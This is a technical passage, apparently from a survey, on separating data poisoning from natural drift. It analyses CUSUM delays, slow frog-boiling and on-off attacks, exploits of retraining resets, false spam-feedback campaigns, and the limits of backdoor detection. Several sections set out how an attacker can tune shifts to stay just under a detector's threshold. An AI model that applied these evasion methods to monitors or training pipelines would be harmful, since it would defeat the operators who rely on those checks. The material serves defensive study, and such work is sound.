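If false alarms are rare, a 10% rise in the variance takes roughly twice as long to detect as a shift of 0.1 in the mean, because each reading provides about half as much evidence. This matters for the chaff attacks on the backbone monitor, which work by raising the variance. The total variance added before the alarm is again largest when σ² is of order 1/√γ, where the total is of order √γ.

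Ramtin and colleagues also generalise the damage to delay × D<sup>ρ</sup>, where ρ is between 0 and 1. The maximum damage is then of order γ<sup>1−ρ</sup>, again at the boundary of covertness. The earlier definition corresponds to ρ = ½, and the harm from squared errors to ρ = 1. The second value is just outside the theorem's range, which is why no slow speed is best in that case.

### A detector tuned to the wrong shift

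All these delays assume that the detector is tuned to the attacker's exact shift, which operators rarely know. If the detector is tuned to μ and the true shift is v, each reading adds μ(v − μ/2) to the sum on average, which is positive only if v is more than half of μ. *An CUSUM Test with Observation-Adjusted Control Limits in Change Detection* (2023) analyses the resulting time to alarm, which grows with the threshold linearly if v is above μ/2, quadratically if v equals μ/2, and exponentially if v is below μ/2.

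In *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid*, Kurt, Yılmaz and Wang (2018) study attackers who falsify meter readings in a power network. They show that a persistent attacker can hide from a CUSUM detector by choosing a distribution equally far from f₀ and f₁ in Kullback-Leibler divergence, so that the detector's running sum doesn't grow on average. If the detector is tuned to a shift of 1, the attacker can use a shift of 0.5.

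Even if the sum doesn't grow on average, its fluctuations eventually set off the alarm. With γ = 10,000, this takes about 73 readings, compared with 15 for a shift of 1. To go undetected for much longer, the attacker has to keep the shift well below the borderline. The table gives the damage before the alarm for three detectors, all with γ = 10,000, calculated from the same continuous-time model.

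| Attacker's shift | Detector tuned to the same shift | Detector tuned to 1 | Detector tuned to 0.033 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 15 | 66 |
| 0.1 | 61 | 282 | 71 |
| 0.033 | 77 | 215 | 77 |
| 0.01 | 56 | 88 | 58 |
| 0.001 | 9 | 10 | 9 |

A detector tuned to large changes lets a slow attacker do almost four times as much damage as the theoretical maximum of 77, whereas one tuned to a shift of 0.033 keeps the damage at or below 77 for every constant shift. The assumption that the operators know μ therefore matters less than it seems, provided they tune the detector to the attacker's best choice. This tuning slows the detection of large changes, so a shift of 1 takes 66 readings to detect instead of 15. Operators can run a second detector tuned to large changes, though this adds some false alarms. Alternatively, they can estimate the new distribution from a window of recent readings, a method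 that *Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) develops.

### Attacking on and off

CUSUM expects a change to last, so an attacker can also stop from time to time and let the sum fall. Kurt and colleagues derive a limit on how long each phase may last. To keep the average of the sum below a level h′, which the attacker sets below the real threshold h, the attacker needs

time on ≤ h′ / D(f₁‖f₀) and time off > h′ / D(f₀‖f₁).

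For a shift of 1 in the mean, both divergences are ½. With h′ = 4, the attacker can add false data to at most eight readings in a row and must then pause for more than eight. The attack is active less than half the time, whatever the level h′.

The condition is necessary but doesn't guarantee that the attack stays hidden, because the attacker controls only the average of the sum. Since ℓ(x) is linear in x for a shift in the mean, short bursts affect the sum almost as a constant shift of the same average size would. A detector tuned to a shift of 1 takes about 73 readings to raise an alarm if the attacker applies that shift in half of all readings, which resembles a constant shift of 0.5. It takes about 2,800 readings if the attacker applies the shift in one reading out of ten, which resembles a constant shift of 0.1.

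Kurt and colleagues propose adding a Shewhart test to catch on-off attacks, since a burst that hardly affects the sum may still produce an extreme single reading. If the attacker adds 4 standard deviations to one reading in every 40, the average shift is again 0.1, but a Shewhart test with γ = 10,000 has a 61% chance of flagging each burst, so detection takes about 65 readings. The test would miss most bursts of 1 standard deviation.

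For persistent attacks with very small shifts, the combined system also runs a chi-squared test on a sliding window. In each time interval, a model of the power network predicts the meter readings, and the detector calculates the total squared prediction error, scaled by its expected size. The detector sorts the last 80 of these values into five ranges that should each hold 16, and raises an alarm if the counts differ too much from that. The combined system stops at the first alarm from CUSUM, the Shewhart test or the chi-squared test.

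The simulations used a standard test network with 14 connection points and 23 meters. In the on-off test, the attacker was active for one interval and then paused for three, and an attack counted as missed if no alarm came within 50 intervals. The Shewhart test made little difference when the operators accepted frequent false alarms, but it clearly reduced the share of missed attacks when they required false alarms to be rare. For very small persistent attacks, the combined system missed far fewer than CUSUM alone. In a test with small false values of random size, it shortened the average delay from 48.0 to 39.5 intervals, with the time to false alarm about 15,000 intervals in both cases. Against ordinary attacks it was slightly slower than CUSUM alone, because the extra tests use up part of the false-alarm allowance.

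These tests assume a well-informed attacker. Kurt and colleagues note that following the real detector's sum would require every measurement in the network. They consider this infeasible, so a realistic attacker would have to plan the bursts with an offline simulation. The chi-squared test flags any departure from the model of normal operation, so an outdated model would cause false alarms.

### A starting point that is uncertain

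The formulas assume that the operators know the distribution of normal readings exactly, but a retrained detector has only an estimate. The average of one week's 2,016 readings has a standard error of 0.022 standard deviations, even if the readings are independent. That is more than twice a shift of 0.01, so one week of data doesn't give a precise enough estimate of the normal average to detect the slower attacks in the table.

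Errors of this size also change the false-alarm rate. For a detector tuned to a shift of 0.1 with γ = 10,000, false alarms come about every 3,900 readings if the estimated mean is 0.022 too low. If it is 0.022 too high, they come about every 30,000 readings, and the delay for a real shift of 0.1 rises from 605 readings to about 860. In more serious cases, the sum can drift in the wrong direction. *Robust Score-Based Quickest Change Detection* (2024) shows runs in which the sum climbs before any change, so only a very large threshold prevents constant false alarms, and others in which it falls after the change, so the alarm comes very late.

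*Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (2012) gives an example with yes-or-no data. The true rate rises from 0.3 to 0.6, but the operators designed the detector for a rise from 0.4 to 0.7. After the change, the detector's sum grows by an average of only 0.06 per observation, compared with 0.19 for a correctly designed detector. Such errors are most likely when the change comes early, before the detector has collected enough data. Each retraining that replaces the reference brings back this risk, because the detector has to start collecting data again.

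### Readings that resemble their neighbours

CUSUM adds up the evidence from each reading as if it were new, so it overcounts when neighbouring traffic readings are similar. If each reading has a correlation of 0.5 with the one before it, and the correlation halves with each further step, the running sum fluctuates as if each reading had three times its variance. For the detector tuned to 0.1, the time to false alarm falls from 10,000 readings to roughly 900. Operators have to raise the threshold to compensate, which delays detection.

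Taking readings more often doesn't necessarily help detection. *Optimal change point detection in Gaussian processes* (2015) examines a version of the CUSUM test applied to a complete record. The analysis suggests that if the extra readings only fill in the same stretch of time more densely, the test may miss a small shift however many readings there are. For a slow attack on the backbone, reading the link every second instead of every five minutes would therefore increase the evidence by much less than the 300-fold increase in data.

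### A ramp instead of a constant shift

A frog-boiling attack usually keeps growing. If the reference stays fixed, the evidence then grows much faster than under a constant shift. When the mean rises by r standard deviations per reading, the total evidence after T readings is about r²T³/6. Setting this equal to log γ gives a rough estimate of how far the mean has moved by the time of the alarm:

rT ≈ (6r log γ)<sup>1/3</sup>.

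If the mean rises by 0.01 per 1,000 readings and γ is a million, the alarm comes after about 9,400 readings, when the mean has moved by 0.09. If the attacker goes ten times more slowly, the alarm comes after about 44,000 readings, but the mean has moved by only 0.04. A slower attack therefore takes longer to detect but moves the mean less before the alarm, which is the opposite of what happens with a per-batch test and a sliding reference.

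This estimate assumes that the detector is given the shape of the ramp. Such a detector is harder to run because the evidence in a reading depends on when the ramp began. According to *Quickest Change Detection with Non-Stationary Post-Change Observations* (2021), the simple update of the sum no longer works, so the detector has to compare many possible starting times, and the comparison is limited to a recent window to keep the calculation manageable. If the window is too short, it leaves out the early part of a slow ramp.

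### What retraining resets

If the backbone operators accept one false alarm a year, or one in about 105,000 readings, the most damaging constant shift is about 0.01. A CUSUM tuned to that shift detects it after 12 weeks on average, assuming a known starting mean and independent readings. Retraining can reset the accumulated sum, the reference, or both.

If the operators reset the sum to zero at every weekly retraining, they lose the evidence from earlier weeks. Testing each week's average separately against the original mean, at the same rate of one false alarm a year, would take about 19 weeks to detect the change. The loss is larger when the time between retrainings is short compared with the time needed to detect the change. With γ = 10,000 and a shift of 0.1, testing each batch of 200 readings separately takes about 770 readings to detect the shift, not much more than CUSUM's 605, while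 testing each batch of 10 takes about 3,600.

Resetting the reference to last week's average every week is worse. A constant shift of 0.01 then raises the chance of an alarm only in the week it begins, from the usual 2% to about 4%.

The attacker can then shift the mean by another 0.01 every week. With the moving reference, an alarm takes about 25 weeks on average, and by then the mean has moved by 0.25. The same weekly test against the original mean would take about four weeks, after a shift of 0.04. Operators who have to move the reference can recover the lost information by adding up its moves, since 25 moves of 0.01 make 0.25. An ordinary CUSUM on the weekly differences recovers only part of this information, because it subtracts an allowance from each difference and discards negative totals.

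If operators retrain on the newest data after every alarm without investigating, even a false alarm resets both the sum and the reference. With γ = 10,000, a slow attacker would get such a reset from false alarms about every five weeks, without having to trigger it.

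## What separates adversarial drift from natural drift

A CUSUM alarm shows that the data have changed, but not why. Adversarial drift differs from natural drift in the motive behind it, which doesn't appear in the readings, so researchers have looked for observable properties that usually accompany an attack.

### Three proposed marks

Sethi and Kantardzic give three distinguishing features of adversarial drift: only the malicious inputs change, the change depends on the deployed model, and it is meant to defeat that model. They add that such drift matters only if it lowers the model's performance.

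Their simulated attacker is trying to evade the classifier. The attacker starts from a known sample, sends the classifier variations on it, and keeps those that the classifier accepts. The attacker then combines and slightly alters the accepted samples to produce many attack inputs. If the operators had deployed a different classifier, it would have accepted different samples, and the attack inputs would have been in a different part of the feature space. All three marks fit this attacker well but fit poisoning much less well.

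One attack on malware detectors is an exception to the rule that only malicious inputs change. Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026), in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, assume that operators retrain on files from shared platforms, where anyone can upload. The attacker adds a fixed set of inconspicuous features to harmless programs and uploads them. The programs stay harmless, so analysts are correct to label them benign. A model that trains on enough of them can learn to associate the added features with harmless software. The attacker later adds the same features to malware, which the model then accepts. Until then, the attack causes drift only in the benign class.

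The operators' drift detector can help this attacker. Yang and colleagues assume that operators add the most drifted samples to the training set, so the most unusual doctored programs are the most likely to enter it. Their experiments also assume that every added sample is poison, which few real attackers could achieve.

The rule would hold if the doctored programs counted as malicious because of their purpose, but operators would then have to know that purpose before they could apply the rule. The chaff on the backbone raises the same problem, since it harms nobody until the flood arrives.

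Natural drift can also affect only the malicious inputs. If the police shut down the largest sender of one kind of spam, only the spam changes, even though nobody was trying to influence a filter. In a real stream, operators will rarely see just one class change. *ADAPT* (2025) notes that drift in malware detection comes from changes in both benign and malicious software, and these changes usually overlap in time.

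Sethi and Kantardzic also describe a case in which nobody could check this mark. In "data nullification", a term they take from earlier work, attackers know the training data so well that their inputs match benign ones on every feature the model measures. Retraining can't separate the two classes, so the operators have to find new features.

### Changes that respond to the model

A better sign of adversarial drift seems to be that it depends on the deployed model, because most honest users don't know that the model exists. But this dependence is hard to observe, because operators see only what happened under the model they deployed. They could run different models on two randomly chosen halves of the traffic and check whether the inputs in the two halves change differently.

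Even a clear result wouldn't prove poisoning. *Trident* (2026) cites evidence that malware developers often submit early versions to public detection tools such as VirusTotal and modify their code until no tool detects it. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes underground services that do this testing for customers, and some that disguise malicious files and offer a warranty. The resulting drift depends closely on the deployed detectors, but the developers only want to evade them and gain nothing from altering the training data.

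Such evasion also counts as adversarial drift, but it calls for a different response from poisoning. Operators should correctly label malware that evaded the detector and retrain on it, but keep poison out of the training data. They therefore can't use a test that recognises only "adversarial drift" to decide whether to include the samples in the next retraining.

Honest people also adapt to deployed models. A publisher whose newsletter keeps landing in the junk folder may reword it until it reaches the inbox. The rewording is a response to the filter, but it makes the filter's decisions more accurate.

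Poisoning may not depend on the current model at all. The uninformed attacker on the backbone sends a fixed amount of chaff at random times. This attack exploits how PCA works in general, so the chaff would be the same whatever the monitor learned the previous week.

### Harm without intent and intent without harm

Operators can't observe an attacker's aim, so in practice they would have to look for a drop in performance, which natural changes can also cause. For example, if engineers reroute a line and the new traffic pattern happens to hide floods on one route, the monitor misses more attacks, as it would after a successful poisoning.

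A poisoned model can also keep performing well. The image classifier of Pang and colleagues did so until the trigger batch, and the poisoned malware model is meant to work normally on every file without the added features.

The table compares the three marks in six cases, using a drop in performance in place of the aim.

| Case | Cause | Only malicious inputs change | Depends on the deployed model | Performance falls |
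|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctored harmless programs | poisoning | no | indirectly, through the attacker's own copies | only on malware with the added features |
| Chaff at random times | poisoning | no | no | when the flood arrives |
| Malware revised until undetected | evasion | yes | yes | yes |
| Newsletter reworded to avoid the junk folder | natural | no | yes | no |
| Rerouted line that hides floods | natural | no | no | yes |
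| Police shut down a spam sender | natural | yes | no | no |

The marks distinguish the evasion case from the others. But once the flood arrives, random chaff and the rerouted line have the same answers in all three columns, even though the chaff is an attack and the rerouting is routine maintenance.

### Single false points and coherent false concepts

Korycki and Krawczyk classify poisoning attacks by how the false points relate to one another. In instance-based poisoning, the attacker injects separate false points, such as real examples with flipped labels or altered features. Attackers often do this while they are still learning about the data. An outlier filter may catch these points if there are few of them, but points from many sources are harder to find. Korycki and Krawczyk expect this kind of poisoning to interfere with adaptation to real drift without causing a false drift alarm.

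In concept-based poisoning, the false points form a coherent group whose neighbouring points share a label, as they would in a real new population. Outlier filters don't help because every false point has many similar neighbours. This attack requires detailed knowledge of the data. It can cause false alarms and push the model in the wrong direction during a real drift.

A frog-boiling attack doesn't clearly fit either type. In any one week, the chaff may be scattered, slightly high readings that look like noise, but over several months the readings form a consistent trend. An operator who classified each batch separately could see only instance-based poisoning, or no poisoning.

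To tell attacks from valid drift, Korycki and Krawczyk suggest assuming that valid drift should become more and more present as the stream goes on, while attacks may come and go and usually make up a small part of the data. This is reasonable for an attacker who injects a burst of false data and leaves. In a frog-boiling attack, however, the false readings become larger or more frequent over time, so they look like valid drift under this assumption. Natural changes can also come and go, as university terms do, or affect only a few customers. Treating slow changes as natural and abrupt ones as attacks fails for similar reasons, because a broken sensor causes an abrupt change and a patient attacker causes a slow one.

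Poisoning even a small share of the data can have a large effect. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues made the spam filter SpamBayes useless with access to only 1% of its training messages.

### Poisoning hidden inside a real drift

An attacker can exploit a natural drift instead of creating one. Korycki and Krawczyk point out that false data injected during a valid drift can contradict the real change, so that the model adapts slowly or not at all. Suppose a link's true average has risen from 100 units to 140, and the attacker keeps a fifth of the readings at 100. A model refitted to this batch puts the average at 132. The operators see a mix of readings at the old and new levels, as they would during natural gradual drift.

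The attacker can instead add to the real change. If honest traffic grows by 2 units a week and the attacker adds 0.4, after twenty weeks the average is 48 units higher, 8 of them due to the attacker. A drift detector would correctly raise an alarm. The operators would investigate, find a new housing development on the line, and probably close the case. To notice the extra 8 units, they would have to know to within about 20% how much traffic the development should produce.

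Five sixths of such a drift is natural and one sixth is adversarial, so it can't be classified as simply one or the other. Rejecting the data would leave the model badly out of date. The operators need an estimate of how much natural growth to expect, and it has to come from a source other than the link's own readings.

Expert labels may be an expensive way to tell adversarial drift from natural drift. Operators who can afford only a few labels usually request them for the inputs that look most informative, and Korycki and Krawczyk note that false data from an apparently new concept will look informative. Even if the expert recognises every false point, labelling those points uses up time and money that the operators needed for the real drift.

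### False feedback to spam filters

The best public evidence of poisoning in working systems comes from webmail. Providers let users mark messages as "spam" or "not spam" and use these reports to improve their filters, so a spammer who controls enough accounts can supply false labels.

In June 2010, Microsoft sued a group of alleged spammers over mail to its Hotmail service. Microsoft's *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010) alleged that the defendants had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark spam as legitimate. Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010) reported an innocent explanation from an associate of the main defendant, who said many users had moved the messages from their junk folders to their inboxes, so the messages weren't spam.

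Under both explanations, many accounts mark the same messages as not spam. If real readers owned the accounts, the filter was wrong and should have learned from their feedback, but if the sender owned them, the feedback was poison. The dispute was about who had opened the accounts, and these sources contain only one side's allegations, not a court's findings.

Bursztein, describing Google's experience, says spammers made at least four large-scale attempts to shift Gmail's filter between late November 2017 and early 2018 by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam".

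Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large web mail provider, where spammers used bot-controlled hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. By grouping accounts according to their votes, the team identified 1.1 million accounts that were probably hijacked, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. They report that their method was nearly ten times as effective as earlier grouping methods designed to find bots that send spam. Even at this low false positive rate, a service with 100 million honest accounts would wrongly flag 170,000 of them.

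These cases show that people try to poison production filters. None of them shows a frog-boiling attack, since Bursztein describes massive campaigns and the other accounts don't describe false votes increasing in small steps. This literature contains no well-documented production case of gradual poisoning, but that is only weak evidence that such attacks are rare, because a successful one would probably look like natural drift to its victims.

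### How well any test can do

Better statistics can't remove this ambiguity completely, and there is an exact limit on what they can do. Let P be the probability distribution of the complete record of data under natural drift, and Q its distribution under attack. Any test divides the possible records into a set A that raises an alarm and a remainder that doesn't. Its false-alarm probability is P(A) and its detection probability is Q(A). The total variation distance between the two distributions is the largest difference that any set can achieve,

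TV(P, Q) = max over all A of |Q(A) − P(A)|,

so for every test

detection probability − false-alarm probability ≤ TV(P, Q).

The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never produce the same record. At a distance of 0, any test is as likely to raise an alarm without an attack as with one. At a distance of 0.3, a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm has at most a 35% chance of detecting the attack.

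Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, apply this reasoning to poisoned training data. They consider N independent samples, which are either all clean or contain a fraction ν from the attacker, with equal odds. Even a tester who knows the clean and the false distributions exactly makes a mistake with a probability of at least

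½ − ½ · νN · TV(clean, false).

With 1,000 samples, a poisoning fraction of 5% and a distance of 0.01 between false and clean samples, the error probability is at least 25%. This bound falls if there are more samples or if the false samples look less like clean ones.

Real operators don't know the attacker's distribution. Pichler and colleagues prove that if the range of possible samples is unlimited, then for every detector there is some clean distribution and some attack against which it does no better than a coin toss. This can happen even when the false samples come from a very different distribution, as long as they can overlap with clean ones. If the range is finite, their formula gives a minimum number of samples that a detector needs. With 20 yes-or-no features, a detector needs about 920 samples to keep its error to at most 10% against every attack at a distance of at least 0.5.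 One of the malware datasets that Yang and colleagues use has 16,978 such features, which raises the minimum to a number with more than 2,500 digits.

The theorem concerns detectors that must work against every possible attack, and Pichler and colleagues stress that detection can succeed in specific settings. A useful detector must assume something about the attacker's behaviour. They also observe that almost all papers on defences report results only for poisoned models and omit the false positive rate on clean ones. The equivalent omission for a retrained detector would be testing it on attacks but never on natural drift.

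Operators also don't know the natural distribution, because natural drift can take many forms, including growth, decline, seasonal change and broken sensors. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) analyses the same problem in tests for AI-written text, where honest students write in many different ways. A test has to keep false alarms low for every form of natural drift, so the limit on detection depends on the natural stream that most resembles the attacked one. If some natural cause could produce streams with the same probabilities as the attack, the distance between the two distributions is zero and no amount of data can distinguish them.

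### A random walk with a small push

Suppose the average traffic on a link follows a random walk whose weekly changes are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. An attacker adds 0.2s every week, always in the same direction. The model tracks the traffic, so the attacker's additions shift the model by their total.

After T weeks the attacker has added 0.2sT. The natural changes partly cancel, so their total has a standard deviation of only s√T. The expected z is therefore

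z = 0.2sT / (s√T) = 0.2√T,

and it reaches 3 when √T = 15, after 225 weeks. With weekly retraining that is more than four years, by which time the added displacement is 45s. In the table, "largest gap" is the total variation distance, the most by which any test's detection probability can exceed its false-alarm probability. The last column assumes a single test at the end of the period.

| Weeks | Added by the attacker | Standard deviation of natural drift | Expected z | Largest gap | Detection probability with a 5% false-alarm risk |
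|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2s | 1s | 0.2 | 0.08 | 7% |
| 10 | 2s | 3.2s | 0.6 | 0.25 | 16% |
| 52 | 10.4s | 7.2s | 1.4 | 0.53 | 42% |
| 100 | 20s | 10s | 2.0 | 0.68 | 64% |
| 225 | 45s | 15s | 3.0 | 0.87 | 91% |

When the expected z reaches 3, the actual z has only a 50% chance of having passed 3. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* cites a result that reliable detection at a distance δ takes on the order of 1/δ² independent samples. Here each weekly change is one sample with δ = 0.08, so 1/δ² is about 157, which agrees with the time scale.

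The uncertainty comes from the natural drift itself, so collecting more readings each week wouldn't help. The calculation already assumes that the operators know every weekly average exactly. Studying the path of the averages wouldn't help either, because the total change contains all the information about a constant push.

A slower attacker can move the mean further before detection if the baseline drifts as a random walk, whereas with a fixed baseline, a slower ramp moves the mean less before CUSUM detects it. If the random walk's weekly steps have standard deviation s, an attacker who adds a × s per week has added 9s/a after (3/a)² weeks. At that point the expected z, the added displacement divided by the standard deviation of the accumulated natural drift, reaches 3. Halving the speed from 0.2s to 0.1s per week increases the time from 225 weeks to 900, or about seventeen years, and doubles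 the displacement from 45s to 90s. An attacker who needs a fixed displacement of 10s can reach it in 25 weeks with an expected z of 2, or in 100 weeks with an expected z of 1.

These figures depend on how natural drift behaves. If natural changes cancel over time, so that the honest average stays around a fixed level with a standard deviation of 3s, one week's average reaches z = 3 after 45 weeks, when the attacker has added 9s. The operators are worse off if natural drift can have a trend, which the example assumes it does not. If honest traffic might also grow by 0.2s a week on average, the attacked stream is identical to a possible natural one, and the largest gap is zero in every row.

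Operators could estimate the natural trend from clean weeks before the attack, but that estimate is uncertain too. With fewer than 225 clean weeks, the expected z never reaches 3, however long the attack lasts. With 450 clean weeks, reaching 3 takes 450 weeks of attack.

### Evidence about origin and motive

The limit applies only to the information the test receives. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a paper on self-improving AI agents, notes that the limit covers everything supplied to a monitor, including reference records. Two streams with identical traffic volumes may differ clearly in who sent the traffic, so giving the test sender data can increase the total variation distance between them.

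Suppose the traffic in the random-walk example enters through twelve sites, whose natural changes are independent and equally large. Each site's weekly change then has a standard deviation of s/√12, or 0.29s. If the attacker controls a single site, the push of 0.2s is 0.69 of that site's standard deviation, and its z reaches 3 after 19 weeks instead of 225. Checking twelve sites gives twelve chances of a false alarm, and raising the threshold to 3.7 compensates for this. Detection then takes about 29 weeks, by which time the attacker has added less than 6s of displacement instead of 45s.

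An attacker who spreads the push evenly over all twelve sites removes this advantage, and detection again takes 225 weeks. But the attacker then has to control all twelve sites, and the operators can look for signs of coordination among them.

Coordinated actions can be detectable even when each one looks innocent. If two honest users each vote on 20 of 10,000 mass mailings at random, they share 0.04 mailings on average. Two accounts that vote for the same spammer's 20 mailings share all 20. If the spammer has 200 mailings to promote and each account votes on a random 20 of them, the two accounts still share 2 on average, fifty times as many as the honest pair. This comparison doesn't depend on how fast the filter is changing, so it can reveal a slow campaign early.

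Ramachandran (2011), in *Mitigating spam using network-level features*, argues that criminals find patterns of shared behaviour harder to change than their messages or addresses, because a bot can't act independently of the other bots in its network. But shared behaviour only shows a shared cause, which may be harmless. For example, thousands of subscribers may move the same newsletter out of their junk folders on the morning it lands there. People can also coordinate openly and with hostile intent, as when users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in 2017, a case Bursztein describes.

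Operators need similar care when they judge a source by its identity. In the Hotmail case, a check on new accounts might have exposed those opened for the purpose, but it would have missed the hijacked accounts that Ramachandran and colleagues studied, whose owners could be real customers with long histories. To catch those, operators would have to check whether an account's behavior had changed, which is itself a drift problem, though a smaller one.

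Asking who gains can narrow the search. False "not spam" votes help whoever sent the messages, and chaff helps someone who later floods the same route. But the gain may become visible only after the attack has succeeded, and Bursztein warns operators not to assume that whoever benefits is responsible. Google has seen many cases in which attackers promoted legitimate content to cover their tracks or to get innocent users punished.

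Even uncertain evidence of this kind can raise the probability of an attack more than years of readings. Suppose one in a hundred slow changes is an attack. In the random-walk example, a typical attacked record multiplies the odds of an attack by 2.8 after one year, which raises the probability from 1% to about 3%. After 225 weeks, at z = 3, the odds have grown 90-fold, but the probability is only 48%. If operators instead find that one person opened all the accounts behind the extra traffic, and this is a hundred times as likely under an attack as under natural growth, the probability immediately rises from 1% to 50%.

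## Detectors designed to tell poisoning from natural drift

Operators often have no evidence about who sent a set of data or why, so several research teams have built detectors that use only the data and the model. Each detector looks for a pattern that its designers expect from an attack but not from natural drift. A proper test would include both slow attacks and natural drifts of similar size and speed. None of the four studies described here made this comparison, although one included very slow attacks.

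### A detector that learns from the stream

Korycki and Krawczyk designed a detector that keeps learning from the stream but gives less weight to data that look false. It is a restricted Boltzmann machine, a small neural network with three layers. The visible layer holds the features of an instance, the class layer holds its label, and a hidden layer between them holds a compressed description of both. The network can rebuild an instance from the hidden layer, and it rebuilds familiar instances more accurately.

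The detector works in five steps:

1. Collect a mini-batch of 25 to 100 labelled instances.
2. Rebuild each instance and calculate its reconstruction error, √[Σ(x<sub>i</sub> − x̃<sub>i</sub>)² + Σ(y<sub>k</sub> − ỹ<sub>k</sub>)²], where x̃ and ỹ are the rebuilt features and label. Average the errors over the mini-batch.
3. Fit a straight line to the averages in a sliding window, whose length ADWIN sets. The slope of the line is the current trend.
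4. Test whether the previous trend helps to predict the new one, using a Granger causality test. If it doesn't, signal drift.
5. Train the network on the mini-batch.

The last step would let false data corrupt the detector itself, so Korycki and Krawczyk add two protections. Ordinary training changes the weight between visible neuron i and hidden neuron j to

w′ = w + η(E<sub>data</sub> − E<sub>recon</sub>),

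where η is the learning rate, E<sub>data</sub> is the average product of the two neurons' values over the mini-batch, and E<sub>recon</sub> is the same average for the rebuilt data. The first protection multiplies E<sub>data</sub> by a factor estimated from the losses in the mini-batch, with a method that limits the influence of extreme losses. The second gives each feature a gate and a model of noise. If a value looks like noise, the gate closes and the network doesn't train on it.

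Both protections react to unusual data, whatever the cause. When a new customer joins a backbone link, the first readings are also unusual and rare, so the network may ignore them until they become common.

A frog-boiling attack may not look unusual. As a simplification, suppose each mini-batch moves the network's average 5% of the way towards the new data, and an attacker shifts the data by 0.01 standard deviations per mini-batch. The gap between the average and the data grows to 0.01/0.05 = 0.2 standard deviations and stays there. The reconstruction error levels off too, so its trend returns to zero while the attacker keeps shifting the data. Even a steadily rising error might not trigger an alarm, because each trend would resemble the one before it.

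The experiments didn't include such an attack. Korycki and Krawczyk used six artificial and six real streams of 1 to 9.6 million instances, including intrusion records and traffic from infected household devices. For instance-based poisoning, they gave false labels to a randomly chosen 5% to 25% of instances. For concept-based poisoning, they inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 instances each. They paired their detector and five others with the same type of classifier and compared the classifiers' accuracy.

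They summarise the results with a measure called Relative Loss of Robustness. At poisoning level l it is

RLR<sub>l</sub> = (M<sub>0</sub> − M<sub>l</sub>) / M<sub>0</sub>,

where M<sub>0</sub> is the accuracy on the clean stream and M<sub>l</sub> the accuracy on the poisoned one. A fall from 90% to 72% gives 0.20. The table shows the combined measure for all poisoning levels, averaged here over the twelve streams. WSTD, which compares old and recent results with a rank test, had the best average rank of the five existing detectors.

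| Poisoning | Labels available | EDDM | WSTD | Robust Boltzmann machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False labels | all | 0.57 | 0.66 | 0.82 |
| False concepts | all | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| False labels | 5–30% | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.74 |
| False concepts | 5–30% | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

These numbers don't fit the formula. A loss should be low for a good detector, but Korycki and Krawczyk rank the highest values as best. Their formula also takes a weighted average of the five levels and then divides by five again, so the result could never exceed 0.2. The published values probably measure how much accuracy the classifier kept, since the paper also reports that accuracy with the robust detector never fell sharply. The scale of the values is still uncertain.

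Korycki and Krawczyk also report that false concepts eventually made the classifier perform worse than random guessing with every existing detector. This is hard to explain because a hundred false concepts of 250 instances each make up only about 2.5% of the smallest streams and 0.3% of the largest. To produce this result, the classifier would have to recover extremely slowly from each one.

Both protections appear to matter. Without them, the Boltzmann machine was only slightly better than the existing detectors. Averaged over the twelve streams, the limit on extreme losses alone raised the score against false labels from 0.58 to 0.71, while the gates alone raised it to 0.65. The gates helped more against false concepts, raising the score from 0.35 to 0.60, while the limit raised it to 0.48. With both protections, the score was 0.76 against false labels and 0.70 against false concepts.

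However, accuracy doesn't show whether the detector told poisoning from natural drift. The study doesn't count how many alarms each caused, and a classifier could be more accurate simply because the detector replaced it less often.

### A classifier trained on past attacks

Operators who have examples of earlier attacks can train a classifier to recognise the next one. In 2011, Becker, Seibert and colleagues, in *Securing Application-Level Topology Estimation Networks*, tried this on Vivaldi, the network coordinate system that frog-boiling had defeated. Each Vivaldi node keeps a running estimate of its own prediction error. The classifier uses the median of these estimates across all nodes, e<sub>t</sub>, to calculate seven inputs:

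- the current median, e<sub>t</sub>
- its differences from the medians one, two, three and four intervals earlier
- the change in the one-interval difference since the previous interval
- the absolute value of that change

The team added the differences because the plain series of medians had not worked well. They then labelled each interval "attack" or "no attack" and trained two kinds of decision tree and a support vector machine.

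The simulations used 1,740 nodes and 200 intervals, with no attack in the first 30% of each single-attack run. When 10% to 30% of the nodes were frog-boiling, the trees had a true positive rate of 98% to 99% and a false positive rate of 1% to 3%. On 500 PlanetLab nodes, the rates were 96% to 98% and 3% to 5%. In simulations of attacks ten, a hundred and a thousand times slower, the rates stayed at about 98% and 2%.

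An attack a thousand times slower should be harder to detect. If the simulated attackers normally moved by 0.25 milliseconds per report, as in the PlanetLab example, the slowest would have needed 4,000 reports to move by one millisecond, while the average delay between nodes was 180 milliseconds.

The trees may instead have learned to tell early intervals from late ones. All nodes joined at the start with the highest possible error estimate, and their errors fell as they found their positions on the map, so the intervals without an attack included this settling period. Becker and colleagues also drew their cross-validation test intervals at random from the same run, so the training data usually contained the intervals just before and after each test interval. They could have checked for this by labelling the last 70% of an attack-free run as "attack" and seeing whether the trees still scored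 98%, but they report no such test.

The reported false positive rates appear to be averages over the two classes, weighted by class size. In one PlanetLab run, 95% of the intervals contained an attack, and the support vector machine's true and false positive rates were both 0.95. In another, the share was 92.5% and both rates were 0.93. A classifier that calls every interval an attack would get these averages, but its false positive rate as the paper defines it would be 100%. One of the trees also has two rates of 0.95 in the first run, so it probably flagged every clean interval too. The averaging makes little difference for the frog-boiling runs.

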